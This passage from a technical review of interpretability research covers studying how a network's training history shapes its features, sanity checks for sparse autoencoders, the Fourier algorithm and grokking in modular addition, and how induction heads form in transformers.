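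Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. Some parts of an organism are vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others are side effects of something useful. Saphra suggests that networks contain similar leftovers, because a language model works very differently early in training than it does later. Neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object seem to be one example. A researcher who finds a leftover that is easy to interpret may well mistake it for the mechanism the model uses.

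In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra turns this into an argument about evidence. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have patterns unique to each mother. European scientists assumed that the patterns were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supported Swynnerton. The cuckoo finch's favoured hosts have more individually distinctive patterns than other birds, and host species that spread to islands without such parasites gradually lose their patterns.

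Saphra applies the same standards to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Other researchers had shown that removing these heads from a finished model does more damage than removing other heads. Saphra doubts that this is enough to show that the heads still serve a function. They might have mattered early in training and then lost their function, while the rest of the network adapted to their output. Removing them would then do damage by disturbing the rest of the network.

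She and her colleagues compared 25 finished models trained from different seeds and found no significant correlation between this attention structure and either loss or grammatical ability. But when they followed BERT through training, they saw the structure appear abruptly at around step 20,000, and scores on a grammar test jumped soon afterwards. Suppressing the structure during training left the model poor at grammar throughout, and promoting it made both the structure and the jump in scores appear earlier.

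This is good evidence that the structure helps a model to acquire grammar. It is weaker evidence that a finished BERT uses those heads, because a model that never develops the structure lacks it both during training and at the end. Saphra sometimes fails to separate these two claims. She warns that tests on a finished model may lead researchers to dismiss a structure that the model needed earlier in training, as an animal might need webbing for gliding before it can evolve wings. But if the structure no longer does anything, a test that finds no effect is correct about the finished model.

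How much researchers need evidence from training depends on how well they learn to analyze finished models. Cammarata believes that people can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If that is right, and the connections prove as easy to understand, researchers will have fewer rival explanations to choose between using the training history.

### Plausible features in untrained networks

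The simplest way to compare a model with its past is to apply the same method to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

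Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the untrained checkpoints from step 0. Others were trained models whose weights the researchers had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activates each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text activated it.

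In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but random weights did relatively worse in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random embedding every time it appeared. The overlap may occur because text is already sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and random layers preserve this structure. An autoencoder could then find a feature for a word even though the model had learned nothing about it.

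Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the average description score didn't reflect. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they represent something more abstract.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let its feature directions move only a little from a random start. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions matched features, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. For targeted edits of the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The researchers also made artificial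 data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability research is prone to false discoveries partly because current tests don't single out one explanation. They want researchers to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives to test it against.

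A random network is a useful control because it shows what a method returns when the network has learned nothing. It hardly counts as evidence about training history, since anyone can make one without access to a training run. Finding a structure at step 0 also doesn't show that it is unimportant later, because training may build on it.

### How far a finding extends

Biderman and colleagues also complain that most circuit studies cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it also exists in GPT-2 medium, in a model trained from another random seed, or in the same model halfway through training. Even a perfect account of GPT-2 small wouldn't settle this, because it would describe only one set of weights.

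Variation between training runs affects how researchers should describe what they find. Biderman and colleagues give the hypothetical claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. This could be true of one model but too specific to describe the mechanism in general, if a different neuron does the same job in the next run. They make a similar point about training data, which is often at least 90 per cent English even when researchers present their results as findings about language models in general.

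Researchers can test how widely a circuit occurs without watching it form, by comparing finished models of different sizes or models trained from different seeds and data. With intermediate checkpoints, they can also test whether the circuit lasts, which matters to a developer who keeps training a model after someone has analysed it. Knowing which conditions make the circuit form would be more useful, because researchers could then predict which models will have it without analysing each one. They would first have to establish those conditions by experiment.

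### Problems with explanations from training

Saphra uses the phrase "just-so stories" for appealing explanations that nobody has tested. The camouflage theory was such a story about what egg patterns are for, and it took comparisons between species and places to expose it. Such stories are just as easy to tell about training, because a researcher who tracks enough properties of a network will find some that rise together. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property, need no training history.

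Her slogan for the field, adapted from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, is that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent. Frank (2025) objects in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* that Dobzhansky's original line about evolution leaves out how natural selection's trial-and-error learning works, which is the part that needs explaining. The same objection applies to training, because gradient descent produced every circuit in the network, so saying that it produced a particular circuit doesn't explain that circuit.

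Researchers also have to study each checkpoint with the same methods they use on finished models. If a method finds unfaithful circuits, running it on 154 checkpoints repeats the problem at each one. A constant error might cancel out when researchers look only at changes between checkpoints, but the error may vary during training. For example, the results of any method that reads internal states through the unembedding will shift as the unembedding changes. Autoencoders also find describable features at step 0, before the model has learned anything, so a graph of how many such features a model has could start high.

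Finally, a component's origin may be a poor guide to what it does now. The history of Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron explains why it responds to an odd mixture of things, but researchers still have to test the finished model to learn what the neuron does there.

### Does training select circuits?

Talk of vestigial parts and competition suggests that training acts on circuits somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms or genes. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (November 2026), a researcher writing as CarolusRenniusVitellius described giving up a strong version of this idea. The researcher had thought of circuits as "units of selection" that might even influence training to preserve themselves, and had treated the exact definition of a circuit as a detail to fill in later. The essay argues that the definition is the main problem, because the Darwinian picture makes very different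 predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

A little calculus shows why. Suppose that two circuits contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$ to the same logit, so that $\ell = c_1 + c_2$, and that both use the weight $w$. If $w$ affects the loss only through this logit, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell}\left(\frac{\partial c_1}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial c_2}{\partial w}\right)$$

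The factor $\partial L / \partial \ell$ approaches zero as the prediction becomes correct. If the first circuit already gives the right answer, the second receives very little gradient, so the two circuits do compete. But the equation holds for any split of $\ell$ into two parts, even an arbitrary one. The update depends only on the sum, so the training rule doesn't determine where one circuit ends and another begins. In the XOR network, 85 working circuits share 18 connections, and there may be no fact about which of them training selected.

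CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes defining a circuit as the parts of a network that training selects together. If this worked, a network's training history would determine which parts researchers should explain as a unit, as well as helping them choose between explanations. The essay describes the proposal as an incomplete synthesis. A sensible first test would be to take a network whose mechanism researchers already understand in detail and check whether the parts that develop together also work together.

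## Why do some small networks generalise long after they have memorised?

Researchers understand few networks well enough for a test of that kind. The best candidate is a small transformer that adds whole numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how the finished network does this, then used this to follow the circuit through training.

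They chose this network because it shows grokking, which means that it fits its training data early, does badly on everything else for a long time, and then generalises quite suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table of results for an operation such as division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information about size or order. When half of the division table was used for training, accuracy on that half was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to catch up.

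Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, on addition modulo 113, in which the result starts again from 0 after 112. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign and predicts the answer. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with a weight decay coefficient of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single update. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy approached that level only after around 10,000 epochs.

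### Addition as rotation

Clocks add in a similar way. If the hour hand turns by 9 hours and then by 5 more, it ends up at 2, because a full turn brings it back to where it started. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. For a modulus $P$, it uses angles that are multiples of

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, is how many times the hand goes round as the number runs from 0 to $P$. For each frequency it uses, the network goes through three steps. (The subscript is left out here.) First, the embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. Next, the attention and MLP layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

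$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This is the difficult step because the network must multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do this because a head's attention weights and the content they multiply can both vary with the input. Two of the four heads compute such products, and the MLP neurons compute the rest.

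Finally, the output weights compare the total with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For each possible answer $c$, $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants, so the network can store them in its weights and compute this step as a weighted sum. The logit for $c$ adds up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies the network uses. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $P$, which is when $c$ is the correct answer.

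Take $P = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. These are the contributions to each answer's logit from frequencies 1 and 2:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

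With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only about 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Adding frequency 2 raises the gap to about 1.60, because both waves peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With $P = 113$ and frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

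### Evidence from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by noticing waves in the network's weights and activations. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and for numbers modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had substantial weight at only six of these, and the later parts of the network significantly used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

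The researchers then looked at the matrix of weights that connects the MLP neurons to the logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, approximated this matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. The algorithm implies that the neurons' activations along these directions should follow $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, and these functions explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in those activations.

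Ablations showed that the network depends on these waves. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. When they kept only those directions, the loss halved. Removing every other frequency from the logits lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The components outside these waves were therefore slightly harmful, and the researchers had not overlooked an important second mechanism.

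This is much stronger evidence than researchers have for most circuits. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small covered only attention heads and a limited set of sentences, whereas this one runs from the embedding to the logits, and the researchers could test it on every possible input. Four more networks with different random starts used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies varied. Every network the team trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the algorithm. Later researchers distinguished two variants, which they named the Clock and the Pizza.

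### Progress behind a flat curve

None of this explains the long delay. To explain it, Nanda and colleagues needed a way to detect the circuit before it affected test accuracy. They borrowed the idea of a progress measure from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a long string of bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which bits determine the label.

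In most of these runs the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly, but Barak and colleagues found evidence that training was making steady progress during the flat period. A random search would sometimes succeed early, and they saw no early successes in a million runs. They also proved for some networks that the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start, so training steadily strengthens the relevant ones. While the loss was still flat, they could track this progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. They define a progress measure as a number that depends on the current state of training and helps predict how long success will take.

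Nanda and colleagues built two measures from the algorithm they had found. Let $\ell$ be the network's logits and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ the part of them made up of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. Then, leaving aside a constant term,

$$\text{restricted loss} = L(\ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = L_{\text{train}}(\ell - \ell_{\text{key}})$$

Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five frequencies that the finished circuit uses. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training data with those frequencies removed. A network that has only memorised its training data should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, because memorised answers don't depend on those five frequencies. As the network comes to rely on the circuit, restricted loss should fall and excluded loss should rise.

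The researchers used these measures to divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

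The network gradually switched from memorised answers to the Fourier circuit over 8,000 epochs, but neither the training loss nor the test loss showed the change. The sum of the squared weights fell during this period, then fell more sharply during cleanup, when the network lost most of what it had memorised.

The test curve doesn't show the change because it reflects the sum of everything that contributes to the logits. In the example with $P = 7$, suppose the network has not trained on the pair 3 and 5. The waves give the correct answer, 1, a logit of 2.00 and the wrong answer, 4, a logit of −0.28. If the remains of memorisation add 2.4 to the logit for 4, the network answers 4. If weight decay shrinks that contribution to 2.2, the network answers 1. Its accuracy on this pair has gone from 0 to 100 per cent although the circuit hasn't changed. In the real network, the circuit also continued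 to strengthen during cleanup, so the last two phases partly overlap.

Here the researchers studied the finished network first, and they could not have defined either measure without doing so. The checkpoints then showed what had been happening during the plateau, but they did not change the account of how the finished network adds.

### Why memorisation gives way

Nanda and colleagues suspected that weight decay keeps a network changing even after it gets every training example right. When they removed weight decay without replacing it, the network never generalised and its excluded loss didn't rise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed this suspicion into a theory with testable predictions.

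A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its training loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more confident. That takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can reduce the sum of its training loss and weight-decay penalty by strengthening the first and weakening the second. Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one, because otherwise generalisation would not be delayed.

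They illustrated this with a simulation in which two lookup tables stand in for the circuits. To produce the same logits, the memorising table needs a norm of 2 and the generalising table a norm of 1, so the memorising table's weight decay penalty is four times as large. The strength of each table is the product of two trainable numbers. The gradient for either number is proportional to the other, so a table with two small numbers grows slowly at first. One of the generalising table's numbers starts at 0.005, while its counterpart in the memorising table starts at 1. With these values the simulation grokked. When they gave the generalising table the larger penalty instead, it never took over. When they started both tables at the same values, the test loss fell without a delay.

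The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs more weight as the dataset grows, whereas a circuit that performs the addition doesn't. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit. As the dataset grew, the first group needed more weight to produce logits of a given size, but the second did not.

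The theory predicts that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and trained them further on a small part of the same data, so no new examples could have overwritten what they had learned. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The idea that grokking is just a long search for the right solution doesn't obviously explain why further training would undo that solution. As the theory also predicts, the dataset size at which accuracy collapsed barely depended on the strength of weight decay. The researchers saw ungrokking on many other tasks.

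The researchers had less evidence for semi-grokking, in which a network trained on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs, at least 6 settled at middling test accuracy after a delay, and one example reached 83 per cent. The theory allowed for this result but did not require it, and they guess that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training.

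Some results fit the idea of a critical size less well. Varma and colleagues describe one network that, trained from random weights on about 2,000 examples, reached about 70 per cent test accuracy. Networks that had already learned to add kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the course of training affects which circuits the network finds. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained on addition modulo 53 never generalised with a weight decay of 1 but did with 5. According to the theory, weaker weight decay should only slow the change, so these networks may have needed more time.

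### Why the delay is so long

Efficiency explains why the network ends up using the generalising circuit, but Varma and colleagues say they don't know why that circuit develops more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the delay as unresolved.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size, they recorded how many epochs a model needed to generalise, and how many it needed to memorise an equally large dataset with random labels. Larger models did both faster, but memorising sped up more. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the data, while larger models memorised first and then grokked.

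The model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking became consistent. The rank correlation across ten moduli was 0.988, although grokking typically began in models about 32 per cent smaller than predicted. This test was not fully independent, because Song and Ye measured the time to generalise on the same task whose delay they wanted to predict. They also made a riskier prediction by extrapolating from formulas fitted to moduli from 97 to 139. They predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently beyond a modulus of about 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. They found five exceptions above 168 but none at 193, 197 or 199. The speed of each process therefore seems to matter, but Song and Ye had to recalibrate their predictions for each training setup and cannot yet derive the formulas from theory.

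### Grokking without weight decay

The main weakness of the efficiency theory, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues' original example, division modulo 97, used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient solutions, but more weakly.

An earlier theory also relied on the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against the weight norm and found that training loss stays low once the norm is large enough, whereas test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only after its norm has shrunk into that range. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

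A shrinking norm can't be necessary, though. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its norm rose. They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which the weights $w$ stay so close to their starting values $w_0$ that the network's output is nearly linear in the change:

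$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

In the lazy regime, the network fits its training data with the random features it started with. It generalises later, when it learns features suited to the task. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier, because small changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger constant lengthened the delay and a smaller one removed it, including in the one-layer transformer from the modular addition study. This is compatible with the two-circuit account, and suggests what the early solution consists of and why the later one takes time.

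Another explanation concerns rounding errors. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once a network has fitted its data, its updates mostly scale up the logits. This delays useful learning without changing any prediction. It can also stop learning altogether, because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct logit is more than about 16 above each of the others, the softmax rounds the correct answer's probability to 1 and its gradient to zero.

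Prieto and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. When they replaced the softmax with a function that avoids the rounding problem, networks that had been stuck at chance generalised without weight decay, while their norms grew substantially. When they removed from each update the part that only scales up the logits, the networks generalised without a long period of overfitting. This probably explains why Nanda and colleagues' network never generalised without regularisation. The delay also disappeared when Prieto and colleagues encoded the numbers as short binary strings, which are harder to memorise, so modular addition doesn't always lead to grokking.

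Delayed generalisation doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions, so a late jump in test accuracy is not enough to show that a circuit has formed. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes a similar point with a simple model that groks without weight decay. Fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and similar learning curves can have different causes. Even when the model has almost learned the useful feature, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can delay high accuracy, much as the remains of memorisation did in the addition network.

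*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that there is still no unified explanation. There may be none if several processes can produce the same training and test curves. For transformers trained on modular arithmetic with weight decay, the circuit-efficiency account has the best record, because it predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it. The lazy-training account better explains how to lengthen or remove the delay.

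### Why Fourier waves?

The reverse-engineered algorithm shows that waves are a good way to do modular addition, but not why gradient descent finds them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives part of an answer for a two-layer network by writing its weights as sums of waves. In the simplified equations, the gradient that strengthens a neuron's output at one frequency grows with the square of that neuron's input at the same frequency. A frequency that starts slightly stronger can therefore grow faster than the others. This fits a remark by Varma and colleagues that the key frequencies are typically those that were strongest at random initialisation, and would explain why different runs settle on different frequencies.

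*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects to analyses that describe the weights as waves from the start, because they assume that waves are relevant. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data, using the largest terms in the gradient.

### Limits of the measures

Restricted and excluded loss depend on knowing the five key frequencies, which the researchers identified only after training, so nobody could have used these measures to follow the original run as it happened. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, and they report broadly similar curves. A researcher using this variant still has to know that the network will use waves, though not which frequencies it will use. More general measures, such as the local learning coefficient, which describes the shape of the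 loss around the current weights, don't require a known circuit.

The two main measures also give an incomplete history because they track only the frequencies that the final network uses. If the network partly built a circuit at another frequency and then abandoned it, the restricted loss would miss it, and the excluded loss would count it together with memorisation. The embedding did keep a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. Varma and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the contributions of all the frequencies, but memorised and computed answers are both correct on the training data, so their method counts some memorisation as part of the circuit.

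The measures also did not predict when test accuracy would jump. All five main runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they generalised at different times, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general threshold for predicting when this would happen. In this respect their measures fall short of Barak and colleagues' definition, under which a progress measure should help predict the time to success.

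It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Grokking depends on a network seeing the same limited data many times, whereas most language models see each text about once in pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) explains why this makes grokking hard to define. A model may have a low loss on a text it hasn't yet seen, because of what it learned from other texts, so there may be no clear moment at which it has memorised the text but not yet generalised. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. It treats what it finds as an analogue of grokking, but such a delay doesn't show that a memorising circuit gave way to a more efficient one.

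Nanda and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which let them separate the two parts of the effect. When they trained it on only 512 examples, it memorised them and generalised later. When they gave it new examples at every step, it had nothing to memorise and the training and test losses stayed together, but both still dropped suddenly as the network formed induction heads.

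## How does a language model acquire the circuit that continues repeated patterns?

Language models train mostly on text they haven't seen before, and they too form induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, over a short stretch of training. The finished circuit is simple enough to explain exactly, so it is a good case for asking what studying its formation adds. Researchers have changed a model's architecture to make the heads easier to form, and have held parts of the circuit fixed while the rest developed.

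### How two heads continue a pattern

The circuit that completes the name Tomas Brandt can continue other repeated patterns in the same way. Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is C. A previous-token head in an earlier layer starts the work by adding information to each position about the token before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
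|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | nothing | "after A" | "after B" | "after C" | "after A" |

At position 5, the current token is B. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to position 3, which is marked "after B". It copies the token there, which raises the logit for C.

The copying uses the output-value part of the head, $W_O W_V$. The query-key part determines where the head attends. From the content $x$ of the residual stream, the head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key $W_K x_j$ at every position $j$ up to $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, its attention weights are

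$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big)$$

Without the previous-token head, $x_j$ at position 3 would contain the token C and no information about the B before it. If $M$ is that head's output-value matrix, the head adds roughly $M x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$. The induction head's score for that position then includes the term

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K M x_{j-1})$$

Training can adjust these matrices until the term is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same and small otherwise. The head therefore matches on B but copies C, the token that followed B earlier.

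Real heads only approximate this rule. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention scores of trained heads with idealised ones and measuring how much of the heads' effect on the loss remained. Perfect attention to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, a simple exact-match rule preserved only about 65 per cent, and matching on two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

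Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one position later. They define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must raise that token's logit.

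### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether these heads account for in-context learning in general. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts a token late in a text than one near the start:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_{500}$ and $L_{50}$ are the average losses on the 500th and 50th tokens. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

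They computed the score throughout the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. In every model with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. In the small models it came slightly earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and took about 2,000 steps, which is sudden only relative to the whole run.

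Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, the only time in training when the loss fell faster for a while instead of more and more slowly. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the large improvement in the score.

The change also made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model before and after the window on the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would make this kind of mistake.

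None of this establishes that induction heads cause the improvement. Models may learn a general ability to pass information between layers at this point, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to develop together. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues saved copies of them at training steps that doubled each time. Most of these models have only one saved copy from between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

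"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports more direct evidence from ablation. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The paper describes this as strong causal evidence. For small models with MLPs, it expresses confidence that the heads contribute, but less confidence that they account for most of the effect, because an MLP layer may combine the outputs of several heads. The large models were not ablated, so the case that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning rests on correlation and on the models' resemblance to small ones.

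The large models contained induction heads with broader abilities. During translation, one head in the 13-billion-weight model attended to the corresponding word in the other language. Another head was tested on lines such as "purple frog", each followed by a number that depended on its combination of categories. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. These few selected examples make it plausible that induction heads play a general role, but they do not show how large that role is.

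The score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion weights, although the larger model predicts better at every position. Most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so the difference between tokens 50 and 500 doesn't capture it. Removing other kinds of heads often improves the score, because it makes ordinary predictions worse and leaves more room for context to improve them.

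Causal evidence now exists for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights on artificial token sequences. When all their induction heads were set to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, so it evidently had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These results apply to only one artificial task.

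### Making the heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could do the whole job. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the key from the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own trainable number $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ converts into a proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is near 0, the key at position 3 of A B C A B describes B, while the value there still describes C. The head can then match on B and copy C without relying on an earlier layer.

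If models acquire in-context learning by forming induction heads, this modification should let a one-layer model acquire it and let deeper models acquire it sooner. As predicted, the one-layer model went through the sudden change that ordinary one-layer models never show, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its unmodified counterpart. The training schedule was the same, so it can't explain the difference.

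The smeared-key experiment is stronger evidence about how the ability originates than ablating a head in a trained model. Ablation tests whether the trained model depends on the head, with the complication that Saphra raised about BERT, but not whether the ability first arose through that head. In the smeared-key experiment, researchers make the circuit easier to form, and the ability appears sooner, or appears where it was absent.

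Ablation is the better test of what a finished model uses, and Olsson and colleagues call it by far their strongest evidence. They rate the smeared-key result as medium evidence for small models and weak for large ones. Blended keys give every head easy access to the previous token, so they could help other mechanisms too. A large model might also start with induction heads and later rely on something else.

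### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

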